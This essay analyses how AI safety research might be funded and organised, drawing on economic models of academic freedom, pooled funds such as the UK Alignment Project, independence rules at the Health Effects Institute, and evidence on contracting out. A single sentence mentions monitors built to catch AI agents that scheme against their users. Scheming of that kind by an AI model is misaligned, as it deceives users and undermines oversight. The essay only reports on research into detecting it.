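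When several scientists work on each stage, moving an idea to a company too soon can lower its chance of success. In the paper's eight-stage example, the best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and gives a 7.8% chance of final success. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because at company salaries it hires only about two scientists for the second stage. But much of the difference comes from the example's assumption that academic pay is zero, which lets the university put an unlimited number of people on the problem.

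The case for freedom is stronger if the alternative strategy sometimes opens up a new line of research. The company then does better than the university only if it gains more than z plus the expected value of those new lines. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein add in their 2005 draft that a manager may not know which strategy is better. If the manager always orders the one that looks more promising at the start, nobody learns whether the other would have worked. Given AISI's doubts about current safety techniques, a manager in alignment research has little basis for ruling out the alternatives.

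Murray, Aghion and colleagues tested a related prediction in *Of Mice and Academics* (2009). The chemical company DuPont held the rights to two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. Academics needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year until the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with the company in 1998 and 1999. Academics then filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

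The study followed citations to more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a new mouse, about 6% of which were covered by the agreements. Citations to the covered papers rose by 30% relative to the others. The number of keywords that had never appeared in work on the same mouse rose by 26%, while the number of familiar ones did not increase. The study shows that academics tried more new directions once a company relaxed its control over a research tool. It does not compare academics with company scientists, because nearly all the citing papers had an author at a public institution.

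### Companies with some freedom, universities with some direction

Few real employers are as strict as the model's company or as relaxed as its university. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. In an extended version of the model, the owner must make an effort to learn which strategy is practical, and otherwise leaves the scientist alone. Owners make more effort as the payoff gets closer, so companies become stricter in the later stages and have to pay more.

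This kind of freedom is fragile because the scientist agrees a salary before the owner decides how closely to supervise, so the company may still interfere too much with early work. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its alignment team the computing power it had pledged, which shows that an employer may not keep a promise nobody can enforce.

Small prizes for practical results can move universities slightly towards the company model. They will persuade scientists who only mildly prefer other work, and leave the rest free to pursue it. A bonus large enough to persuade everyone would usually cost more than hiring the same people in a company and telling them what to do. A public funder could therefore combine ordinary grants with modest prizes for early alignment research. If it needs a particular test by a particular date, it should go to an organisation that can assign staff to the job.

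### What scientists will give up for freedom

The model depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. Stern looked for this trade-off in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999 working paper; final version 2004), using a survey of 107 biologists, most of them finishing postdoctoral research. Stern compared the offers each person received, because the best scientists may get both more money and more freedom, which would make comparing different people's salaries misleading. Of the 107 biologists, 66 had more than one offer of a research job.

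Stern found that employers that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less pay. The difference disappeared when he ignored which scientist had received each offer, as one would expect if better scientists get better offers of every kind. The estimate is fragile because more than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so it depends on the roughly a dozen that did not. The difference was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when he left out academic jobs.

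Aghion and colleagues take the pay gap to be 20% to 30% and suspect that it understates the value of freedom. Some scientists would not work for a company at any realistic salary, so comparisons of job offers leave them out. Companies also have to pay the supervisors who direct the research.

A figure for biologists in the late 1990s may not apply to AI researchers today. Stanford HAI cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages of $100m or more. Companies also have the best computers, so a researcher may have to leave a university to work on the most interesting question. For that researcher, z is small, or they may even prefer company work.

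High pay outside research is a further problem for universities. In the model, R is what a scientist could earn outside research, and the paper's example is driving a taxi. A safety researcher's alternative may be building products for a frontier developer. A university can start projects too early for any company only if αz is greater than R. In the worked example αz is £80,000, so the university would lose this advantage if its scientists could earn more than that outside research. Neither the university nor a company would then find the earliest work worth paying for without other reasons.

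### Public value, private value and time

Aghion and colleagues deliberately assume in their model that the company collects the whole value of a successful project, to show that universities would be useful even if companies could profit from every idea. This assumption leaves out much of the problem in safety research. Suppose that success at the late stage is still worth £5m to the public, but the company can collect only a tenth of it. The company then expects to earn £50,000 from a scientist who costs £60,000, so it drops the project. A university that values the public benefit still expects a gain of £360,000.

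A subsidy of a little over £10,000 would change the company's decision. But the company's authority over its scientists becomes a danger if the finding might delay a product. In the model, a company uses that authority to keep scientists working on the valuable question, but a company that would rather not know the answer can also use it to move them to a different question.

The argument for freedom also does not apply to every public body. AISI can direct its staff, who are civil servants, so in the model's terms it resembles a company without a product to protect. This makes AISI suited to late-stage work such as testing an AI model before release, where somebody has to do the dull tests on time and the developer has a stake in the result. The case for universities is stronger in the search for new approaches to alignment, which is closer to the first stage of the drug project.

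Public institutions have interests of their own. Varma cites reports that Sheffield Hallam University halted a human-rights project after pressure linked to the Chinese authorities, and that British universities' reliance on fees from Chinese students encourages self-censorship. A university that depended on an AI company's donations could face similar pressure. Ministers may also prefer results that attract little attention when they are seeking investment from the company being tested.

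Finally, the model has no deadline, so a success is worth the same whether it comes this year or in ten years. But Gan argues that early safety knowledge lowers every later risk, which favours whoever can produce results soonest. Academic freedom looks less attractive if scientists who turn to other questions cannot return to the problem in time.

### Can academics study the models that matter?

Aghion and colleagues assume that academic and company scientists have the same chance of success when both follow the practical strategy. That is doubtful in AI safety, where an academic may not have access to the AI model being studied. In the early-stage example, the university's small gain disappears if its scientist's chance of success falls from 10% to 9%.

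The real gap in access is probably much larger than that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Even Stanford HAI concedes that universities are short of computing power and data and lack the right balance of researchers and software engineers.

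Chesterman and Loy point out that researchers with little money often rely on the free versions of commercial models, which the companies can restrict, slow down or withdraw at any time. A company may withdraw a model before a three-year study of it is finished.

The companies do offer researchers help. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, lists research programmes from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US public scheme. It also lists Google Cloud credits that Stanford HAI distributes as grants, so even a leading advocate of university research passes on company resources. Such programmes can make research cheaper, but researchers cannot use credits for a released model to inspect its training or examine a version that the company has not released.

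Critics of academic safety research worry that it will miss the main problems, because some failures may appear only in the most capable models, or only when a model runs for days with access to many tools. Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI invited it. A university team with a grant but no invitation would have had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

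One reply is that researchers can learn a good deal from smaller models. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) cites work from industry and academia in which safety methods designed on small models also worked on larger ones. It proposes requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a much smaller version trained with the same data and objectives. Academics could develop methods on the small version, and the company could then apply them to the large one.

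Universities can do some kinds of safety research without access to the newest systems. For example, they can invent a way of reading a model's internal workings or show that a popular safety test is flawed. This approach works poorly for finding faults in a particular frontier model, which may have dangerous abilities that smaller models lack. A method developed on a small model can still work on the large one, but somebody has to run it there. If university researchers don't have access, that would often be the company.

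More public money would narrow only part of the gap. It can pay for computing and engineers and keep a team together after a company loses interest, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model that the owner does not want to share. Even AISI depends on voluntary commitments for access, so companies can still decide which of their models public researchers see.

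## The case for joint institutes and pooled funds with independence rules

Supporters of joint institutes and pooled funds accept that outside researchers need the companies. They would take the companies' money, computing power and access, but under rules that keep donors from choosing projects, appointing researchers or controlling publication.

Companies can benefit from giving up this control. If a developer both funds and runs a study, critics will discount a favourable result. Regulators and customers are more likely to believe researchers whom the developer could neither choose nor silence. Pooling funds also makes it easier to pay for findings that competitors can copy for free, because several of those who benefit share the cost.

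OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5m grant to a British government fund, argues that outside teams should explore ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. Some of that work would matter most if companies' current methods stop working as models improve. A company has little reason to employ many people to prepare for the failure of its own approach, but it may pay a modest sum for others to do so.

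### The rules and the abuses they block

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) published the fullest set of independence rules, *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships*, in 2014. Many of its 56 principles respond to medical scandals in which drug companies hid unwelcome results and wrote papers that appeared under academics' names. The AAUP wrote the principles for universities, but a pooled fund or joint institute could adopt most of them.

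| Rule | Abuse it blocks |
|---|---|
| Academics hold most of the votes on the bodies that run a partnership | The sponsor takes over the partnership's direction |
| Independent experts review proposals, and academics have a majority on the committee that makes awards | The sponsor funds only the methods that tend to favour its product |
| People who make awards have no financial interest in them and cannot fund their own laboratories | Insiders share out the money |
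| The sponsor has no say in hiring or evaluating academics | The sponsor has a critic removed or an ally appointed |
| Researchers can see and analyse the complete data | The sponsor hands over only the favourable part |
| The sponsor can delay publication only briefly, and cannot demand changes | The sponsor buries a bad result |
| The sponsor gives at least three months' notice before it cuts funding, and pays salaries until then | The sponsor punishes an unwelcome finding by ending the project |

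The rule on complete data addresses what went wrong in Meta's election study. The rule on awards still allows a sponsor to sit on the committee that awards the money. The AAUP accepts this as long as academics can outvote the sponsor, but supporters of complete separation would keep the sponsor off the committee.

Independence rules work better for money than for access to models, because a company can withdraw access partway through a study. A broader notice rule would require a company that agrees to a study to keep the model available until the researchers finish.

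### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 as a pooled fund of more than £15m for research on aligning AI systems and controlling misaligned ones. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund's partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the public funders ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and Anthropic. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, offered up to £5m in computing credits.

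This was a lot of money for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had paid for about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.)

The selection had two stages. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget, as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains. AISI then assigned experts, called research sponsors, to judge the proposals, each of which had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and come from a team that could deliver it.

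Shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project spent three or four weeks with a research sponsor, who advised them on methods, risks and costs. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. Research sponsors could not sit on the final panel. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says this was to avoid "advocacy bias", meaning that sponsors might favour proposals they had helped to write.

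UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The rule about the final panel therefore applied only after about seven in eight applications had been rejected. Research sponsors judged those applications at the first stage, so AISI's own experts had more influence on the outcome than the rule suggests.

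Most awards were to be between £50,000 and £1m. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. By the time it announced the grants in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27m, an average of £450,000 per project if all of it went to the first 60. OpenAI contributed $7.5m (about £5.6m), roughly a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also joined. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the amount of OpenAI's contribution but not Microsoft's or Anthropic's, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the fund came from AI companies.

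### What donors can see and decide

Companies that pay into the fund can help choose its grants. Under AISI's guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and final decisions are based on these reviews.

OpenAI says that its money did not influence the process and only paid for more projects that had already passed review. The timing supports this, because OpenAI joined after experts had assessed a large pool of proposals, whereas Anthropic had been a partner from the start. But OpenAI's restraint is its own policy, and the fund does not require it of other donors. AISI's account of the first round describes expert reviewers and a moderation board, and mentions no scoring by funders. There is no sign that a company picked a grant, but the rules would have allowed it.

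Donors may also read the proposals. Applicants had to let AISI and its partners process the information in their forms, including their collaborators, budget and research idea. The guidance requires compliance with data-protection law but sets no other limit on how funders may use that information. An academic with a new way of exposing faults in a donor's models might reasonably hesitate to submit it.

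UK AISI says seven outside advisers guide the fund's "direction and research focus", which leaves unclear whether any of them helped to choose grants. The advisers include Sydney Levine, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who sits on OpenAI's board; and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the grants. AISI told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first quality review onwards. Under the AAUP's rule, nobody with a stake in an award should take part in making it. Outsiders could check this if AISI published who withdrew from which decisions.

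### Companies that apply for money

Companies could apply too, but only some of the funders would consider them. Universities and nonprofits received grants, while companies could be offered venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. Under British subsidy law, a company that sells goods or services could also be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over the previous three financial years.

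The grant agreement used by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funded AISI at the time, also requires the research to be non-commercial. Public money in the Alignment Project was therefore meant mainly for universities and nonprofits, and the mix of public and private is among the funders. AISI did not say in its announcement how many of the 60 grants went to companies. Of the three projects the announcement describes, LawZero runs one, economists at Yale and MIT lead another, and Stanford researchers lead the third.

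The Stanford project aims to make training AI models more predictable, so that developers can steer them towards safer behaviour. It will also test whether a change to the models' design makes training faster and improves performance, which would be useful to any developer. LawZero's project aims to make a model's reasoning easier for people to inspect, which would also be useful to companies.

Most alignment research is like this, and few of the projects are likely to produce a finding that delays a donor's product, so the Alignment Project has not faced a hard test of its independence. A pooled fund for investigating accidents, or for checking companies' claims about their own models, would face one much sooner.

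### The government's own powers

Rules against interference by companies do not restrain the government, which is also a donor. Under DSIT's standard agreement, the department can change the scope of a project or the size of the grant with reasonable written notice, but the researchers may not change the project themselves. The Alignment Project's version of the agreement also lets either side end it with 30 working days' notice, instead of the department's usual three months, which is the AAUP's minimum.

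The department can also suspend a grant, or demand all of it back, if an employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute". It may refuse to let researchers accept other money for the same project. It pays monthly, after the work is done, so a small nonprofit could quickly run short of money if a dispute delayed one claim.

Some of the grant terms protect independence. Researchers own what they produce and can use the grant to pay for publishing results, giving evidence to parliamentary committees and offering independent policy advice, but not for lobbying. The government receives a free licence to use the work and may pass that licence on to others, including companies. This may be an advantage for safety methods, since the public gains most if every developer adopts them.

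Much of this wording is standard in British government grants, and ministers have good reasons to want to recover money from a fraudulent or failing project. But the disrepute clause is broad enough to cover a researcher who truthfully criticises AISI. Applicants could not negotiate the terms, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*, although grants paid by other coalition members might have different ones. Ministers can also pressure joint institutes, as they did with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025.

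### The second round

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open in the summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told potential applicants the same. A later notice on the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

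The notice gives no reason, but many of the people who ran the fund were leaving to start Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and researchers from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, $160m is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27m.

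The departures are the most likely explanation for the missing round. The abolition of DSIT in July may also have contributed, since the department had run the application system and issued the government's grants. The donors had not withdrawn, and all the large companies were still listed as backers of the fund when AISI announced that it was unlikely to repeat the programme.

Pooled funds can be easy to stop, and independence rules do not address this weakness. The Alignment Project has no board or staff of its own, so it depends on a team inside a government institute. A researcher who planned to apply in the summer had nowhere to appeal. A joint institute with its own director and several years of funding would be harder to stop, but it would cost more to set up and be harder to close if it did poor work.

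Researchers can still apply to funds closer to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs the AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports grants of more than $5m to 11 recipients, including Apollo Research, a safety organisation building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The grants followed calls for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the testing of AI agents and synthetic content. These are useful subjects, but an association of the companies under study manages the fund.

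### The Health Effects Institute

Air pollution research has a joint institute old enough to show whether independence rules last, which AI safety does not yet have. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, has studied the harm done by vehicle emissions since 1980. Typically, about half of its core budget has come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and about half from the makers of vehicles and engines.

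HEI keeps its sponsors away from the science through two committees of outside experts. The Research Committee runs open competitions and selects the studies. The Review Committee, which has no part in the selection, assesses each study when it is finished. HEI publishes the results, favourable or not, with the Review Committee's commentary. It does not recommend regulations, so neither sponsor can expect its support for a policy.

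The arrangement faced a serious test after the EPA set its first limits on fine particles in the air in 1997. The agency had relied partly on two studies, one by Harvard researchers in six American cities and the other using data from the American Cancer Society. Industry groups objected that outsiders could not check the data. HEI commissioned a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to reanalyze the original records.

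The Harvard study had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Krewski's team calculated 28%. For the Cancer Society study, the original figure was 17% and the team's was 18%. The team also tested many other explanations for the difference, but none eliminated it. HEI published the work in 2000. The vehicle makers had helped pay for it, and its findings supported tighter limits on pollution.

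HEI has also published results that weakened a finding that supported the EPA's position. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the default settings of a common statistics program had distorted their HEI-funded study of 90 American cities. They had estimated that daily deaths rose by 0.41% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. The corrected figure was 0.27%, or lower still with a different method. HEI had the revised results reviewed and published them in 2003.

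In both episodes, HEI published something unwelcome to one of its main funders, though two episodes do not prove that sponsors never influenced it. Equal funding from the EPA and the vehicle makers is important to this record, but that balance is vulnerable because the EPA's half depends on Congress and on whoever runs the agency. If that money stopped, the vehicle makers would become the main funder, and the same committees would have to work without another large funder to balance the industry's influence.

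HEI is also slow compared with AI development. Krewski's team took about three years, and in that time a developer may release several generations of models.

### The alcohol trial that NIH stopped

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had rules against donor influence too. One of its institutes, which studies alcohol abuse, planned a trial to test whether a drink a day protects against heart disease. For around six years, about 7,800 people would either have one drink a day or abstain. Five drinks companies pledged $67.7m of the roughly $100m cost.

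The companies' money reached the researchers through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a separate charity that Congress created to accept private gifts. The donors had no formal role in designing or running the trial, and NIH policy prohibited its staff from asking for donations.

In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that officials and scientists had courted the industry years earlier. NIH suspended enrolment and asked a working group of its advisory committee to investigate. The group reported in June that in 2013, before NIH invited anyone to apply, staff at the alcohol institute had begun discussing the trial with drinks companies and with the scientist who later led it. Some staff hid these contacts from colleagues. The discussions gave the scientist an advantage over any rival and appeared to frame the research to show that moderate drinking was good for health.

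The trial's design had the same slant. It was large enough to detect a benefit to the heart, but too small and too short to show whether a daily drink caused more cancer. NIH cancelled the trial that month, after 105 people had enrolled.

### Why the rules held at HEI and failed at NIH

The foundation's safeguards took effect when the money arrived. By then, NIH staff had discussed the research question, the likely result and the lead scientist with the donors. The companies did not need to interfere with the trial, because officials who wanted their money had already planned a study the companies would like. The people raising the funds committed much of the misconduct, but the rules were restraints on donors.

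HEI's sponsors fund a whole programme, and its Research Committee then decides which studies to commission, so it doesn't have to persuade a carmaker to back each one. The sponsors also have different interests, so either the EPA or the vehicle makers would have reason to object if HEI favoured the other. By contrast, all five companies behind the alcohol trial stood to gain from the same result.

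The Alignment Project has some of HEI's strengths. Donors support a programme of 60 projects, chosen in an open competition, and no single project is likely to matter as much to a company as the alcohol trial did to brewers. But the same body raises the money and runs the selection, as at NIH. AISI also needs some of these donors to let it test their models. An official who wanted to keep a developer in the coalition might pass over a proposal that was awkward for the company, even if the company hadn't asked. AISI's published rules cover the relationship between research sponsors and applicants in detail, but barely address AISI's own relationship with its donors. Having a separate body raise the money would remove much of the temptation to favour donors.

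HEI's review of finished work would be easy to copy. Its Review Committee checks whether the findings are right, and the committee's members have no earlier decision to defend. By contrast, the Alignment Project's own team reads each final report to check that the researchers delivered what they promised.

Donors with opposing interests would be much harder to find for AI safety research. AI developers compete with each other, but all of them would lose from costly restrictions. Governments want both safe AI and the companies' investment. Some charities are strongly motivated to find faults, and they might fill the EPA's role if they paid as much as the companies and had as many seats.

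Vehicle makers also had a stronger reason to cooperate than AI developers do. The EPA was going to regulate emissions whatever they did, so they gained from evidence the agency would accept. British AI developers' commitments are still voluntary, and a company that dislikes an institute's findings can leave.

HEI's researchers, like climate scientists, could collect data without the industry's permission, so HEI's history is a better guide to handling companies' money than to securing their cooperation. Before the studies were chosen, an AI safety institute would need developers to promise access to their models for a fixed period. Developers would also need to give critics the same terms as everyone else.

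## Does mixed provision cost the public less?

The claim that partnerships with companies save public money combines four claims: that the partner does each unit of work for less than a public body would, that it adds money of its own, that the work would not have happened without the public contribution, and that the government spends little on writing the contract and checking that the partner keeps to it.

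Hiring a company that charges less than a public laboratory may not save the government money if the company would have done some of the work anyway. Suppose a company offers to do for £80 what would cost a public laboratory £100, and the government spends £4 managing the contract. The saving appears to be £16. But if the company would have done 16% of the work without the contract, the government has paid £84 for additional research that would have cost £84 at the public laboratory, so it has saved nothing.

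AI safety has too few cases to test these claims, so most of the evidence comes from local services, physics laboratories and industrial research.

### What contracting out saves in other services

Economists have studied this question longest for water and refuse services. Bel, Fageda and Warner (2009), in *Is Private Production of Public Services Cheaper than Public Production?*, combined the econometric studies of both services in a meta-regression, a method used to look for a common effect across studies and for reasons their results differ. They found no genuine cost saving from private production. The results varied with the period, the characteristics of the service and the policy environment.

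Warner's *Water Privatization Does Not Yield Cost Savings* describes the 17 water studies. The British studies covered as few as 10 municipalities, and the largest study, in a developing country, covered 655. Eleven found no difference in cost. Three, all American studies from the 1970s and 1980s, found private production cheaper. There was also evidence that studies were more likely to be published if they found savings. Water is poorly suited to contracting because there is so little competition. US local governments surveyed in 2007 reported an average of 0.79 alternative suppliers. There is just as little competition for testing unreleased AI models.

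Other reviews are more favourable. A 2015 conference draft by Petersen, Hjelmar and Vrangbæk, *Is Contracting Out Still the Great Panacea?*, cites an earlier survey by Graeme Hodge that found savings of 6% to 12% after deducting the costs of contracting. Individual results in the draft's own review range from a 45% saving on Irish refuse collection to a 16% to 21% increase in the cost of American school buses. The published version, *Is Contracting out of Public Services still the Great Panacea?* (2018), covers 49 studies from 2000 to 2014 and found that savings shrank over time and were much greater in technical services than in social ones. *Is private production of hospital services cheaper than public production?* (2020) analysed 61 estimates and found that public hospitals were cheaper, although private ones did better on productive efficiency.

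*Outsourcing Public Services* (Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson, 2019) is the most useful review for judging research. It ranks seven services by how hard it is to write a contract for them, and excludes studies that made no serious attempt to allow for differences between places that contract out and places that don't. Five of the seven services show the pattern.

| Service | Difficulty of contracting | Result of contracting out |
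|---|---|---|
| Refuse collection | Very low | Mostly cheaper, with no loss of quality |
| Road maintenance | Intermediate | Cheaper, with quality maintained where anyone measured it |
| Job placement | High | No better than public provision in five randomised experiments, and worse in some |
| Prisons | Very high | Quality evidence mostly favours public prisons; no results on cost |
| Residential youth care | Very high | Cheaper but with more reoffending in one study; no difference in quality in another |

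A council can easily see whether a contractor has emptied the bins, but only the provider of youth care knows how good the service is. Economists call such a service a credence good. Searching for faults in an AI model is closer to youth care, so savings on refuse collection are a poor guide to savings on safety research. They may be a fair guide for a tightly specified job, such as building a test to an agreed design.

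The job-placement experiments also show how a payment rule can waste money. In France, private agencies received a fairly large payment for each jobseeker they enrolled, which gave them an incentive to enrol many people and concentrate on those who were easy to place. Intensive counselling by the public employment service was twice as effective. A safety contract that paid by the number of tests would give contractors a similar incentive to run many tests and favour the easy ones.

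Some of the savings come from competition and have little to do with private ownership. Andersson and colleagues report a British study of refuse collection in which costs fell by the same amount whether a private company or the council's own team won the tender. A government could get some of this benefit by letting AISI's staff, nonprofits and companies bid for the same work, provided they all had access to the models.

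### Britain's National Physical Laboratory

Most of these studies compare the price a government pays with what its own staff would cost. Sometimes the price is low because the contractor is losing money, as happened at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute.

Serco, an outsourcing company, had run the laboratory since 1995. In 1998 the Department of Trade and Industry signed a separate 25-year contract for new buildings with Laser, a company that Serco owned jointly with the builder John Laing. Laser was to borrow the money, build more than 400 laboratories at a planned cost of about £96m, and receive £11.5m a year once they were ready. Some rooms needed extremely steady temperatures or protection from sound too low to hear, which the design could not provide. The department doubted the design but did not make Laser prove that it would work. Later it did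 not impose a solution because it wanted the risk to stay with Laser.

The department and Laser ended the contract in December 2004, and the department paid £75m for Laser's interest in the buildings. According to the National Audit Office's *The Termination of the PFI Contract for the National Physical Laboratory* (2006), the public had by then invested about £122m in buildings worth £85m, and the private side had lost at least £100m. The auditors concluded that the department did not get full value for money in the short to medium term but protected itself against a worse outcome. Public Finance (2007) reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee blamed a flawed procurement process and the naivety of both sides.

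The National Audit Office expected the department to invest about £140m in total, against an estimate of around £130m when it signed the contract. The overrun of 8% was modest for a project that failed so badly because shareholders, lenders and builders absorbed most of the loss. Risk transfer is meant to protect the public in this way, but companies that have lost £100m will ask for more money next time. The department had also kept its old laboratories, where scientists worked throughout. A government that closed its own testing team before a contractor had proved itself would have no such fallback.

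These sums concern the buildings and do not show whether Serco ran the laboratory cheaply. Serco's *Re Contract* (2003) put the value of the contract to run it at about £500m over ten years, and claimed that revenues and scientific staffing had grown under the company's management. In 2012 the science minister, David Willetts, decided not to renew the contract, saying that the laboratory and its site offered opportunities that would be hard to realise under an extension (Times Higher Education, *Minister eyes postgraduate plan for national lab*, 2012). The government bought the operating company and took ownership in January 2015, with the universities of Surrey and Strathclyde as partners. The return to public control is therefore weak evidence about cost in either direction.

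### The management fee at Los Alamos

The nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos is a clearer comparison, because the same institution changed contractors. The US government owns the site and pays for the work, while a contractor employs the scientists. The University of California was the contractor from 1943, and its annual fee was less than $10m. In 2006 a partnership of the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other companies took over, and the fee grew to about $60m.

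Officials told a study committee that they had raised the fee to attract industrial bidders. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), lists other costs of the change. The new contractor owed a New Mexico tax that the university, as a public body, had not paid, and the government had to put $30m into the pension fund. The total added cost was on the order of $100m a year, or about 6% of the $1.68bn the laboratory received from the Department of Energy for science and engineering in 2010.

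The committee found that the new contracts had significantly increased running costs at Los Alamos and its sister laboratory, Livermore, leaving less money for science. It found no evidence that pursuing the fee had distorted how research was managed. Its cost estimates are rough. For Livermore, the committee calculated a $70m increase in overheads, while the laboratory's director put it at $130m. Livermore officials also reported that lower payments into the university's pension scheme had offset much of the rise in fees and pension costs.

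The old arrangement also cost the public more than the university's low fee. *Energy Management* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that unusual clauses in the university's contracts had limited the department's authority. The resulting management problems led to the loss of millions of dollars' worth of government property and to excessive subcontracting costs.

The larger fee did give the government something to withhold. The contractor received $6.25m of a possible $63m for 2014, according to *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight. That year, waste that Los Alamos had packed improperly contributed to an accident at an underground store in New Mexico. The store closed for nearly three years, and the recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars, several times the maximum fee the government could withhold.

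The contractor then lost the contract over its safety record, and in 2018 a partnership of two university systems and the nonprofit Battelle replaced it at a lower fee. According to GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019), officials expected the change to save $76.1m over ten years, and the competition cost about $14.8m. The expected net saving of about $61m is tiny compared with the contract's value of $11.3bn in its first five years. Los Alamos shows that a profit-seeking partner can cost more than a university doing the same job, but civil servants have never run the laboratory, so its history offers no comparison between contractors and government staff.

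### What the contract itself costs

Governments rarely count what they spend on arranging and managing contracts. Petersen, Baekkeskov and Potoski (2019), in *Measuring and Managing Ex Ante Transaction Costs in Public Sector Contracting*, collected figures for 72 contracts from 47 Danish local governments. Specifying the service, assessing bids and negotiating terms cost an average of 2.7% of the contract's value, ranging from 0.2% for dental care to 7.6% for information technology. These figures exclude costs that arise after the contract starts, such as those of inspections and disputes.

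Sellers also spend money on dealing with the buyer. Companies in *Same Product, Different Price* estimated this spending at 8% to 10% of a contract's value, and about a third higher when the buyer was a government than when it was another company. They presumably recover most of it through the price, so adding it to the government's costs would count it twice.

Complicated projects need more supervision. The Department of Trade and Industry spent £8m on advisers for the National Physical Laboratory's buildings between 1998 and 2004, according to Building's *QS's part in disastrous PFI scheme revealed in national audit office report*. That is about 8% of the planned construction cost. Research on unreleased AI models would also need terms for security, access and publication, so it seems sensible to assume a figure nearer 8% than 2.7% until somebody measures it. Public provision also has administrative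 costs, so only the difference between the two counts against contracting.

Much of the work in awarding grants falls on applicants. If each application to the Alignment Project took a week to write, which is a guess, the 740 or more unsuccessful ones took over 14 years of researchers' time.

### When researchers are scarce

Public money can also raise the price of research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argues that this happens because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of trained scientists grows slowly. When a government spends more, employers bid against each other for the same people, and part of the money goes to higher pay. Using US survey data on wages, he found significant rises, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates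 of what research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers have a combined salary budget of £150m a year, which pays for 1,000 safety researchers at £150,000 each. The government then adds £15m, which would pay for 100 more researchers at the old salary.

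If the elasticity is ε, total spending rises by a factor of 1.1, pay rises by a factor of 1.1^(1/(1+ε)), and the number of researchers rises by a factor of 1.1^(ε/(1+ε)).

| Supply elasticity | New pay | Hired with the public money | Lost by other employers | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £163,600 | 92 | 83 | 9 |
| 0.5 | £159,800 | 94 | 62 | 32 |
| 2 | £154,800 | 97 | 31 | 66 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the government has 94 researchers on its projects, but the field has gained only 32, at a cost of about £465,000 each. The other employers still spend £150m but employ fewer researchers. Goolsbee likewise argues that higher wages displace some of the research at companies that receive no public money.

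Meta's reported offers of $100m or more suggest that very few people can do the most senior AI research jobs, and a government that tried to attract those people would mostly be raising their pay. High pay does not show how strongly the supply of researchers responds to pay, however, and the response may be much larger among less senior staff. The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest that many people would do safety research for ordinary academic pay, though not all of them would have been good at it.

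The table also counts everyone who leaves for another employer as a loss to safety research. Safety research gains a researcher when higher pay draws someone away from making models more capable, but not when it draws someone from another safety team. Some of Resolution's founders came from AISI, so part of its $160m will pay people who were already doing safety research.

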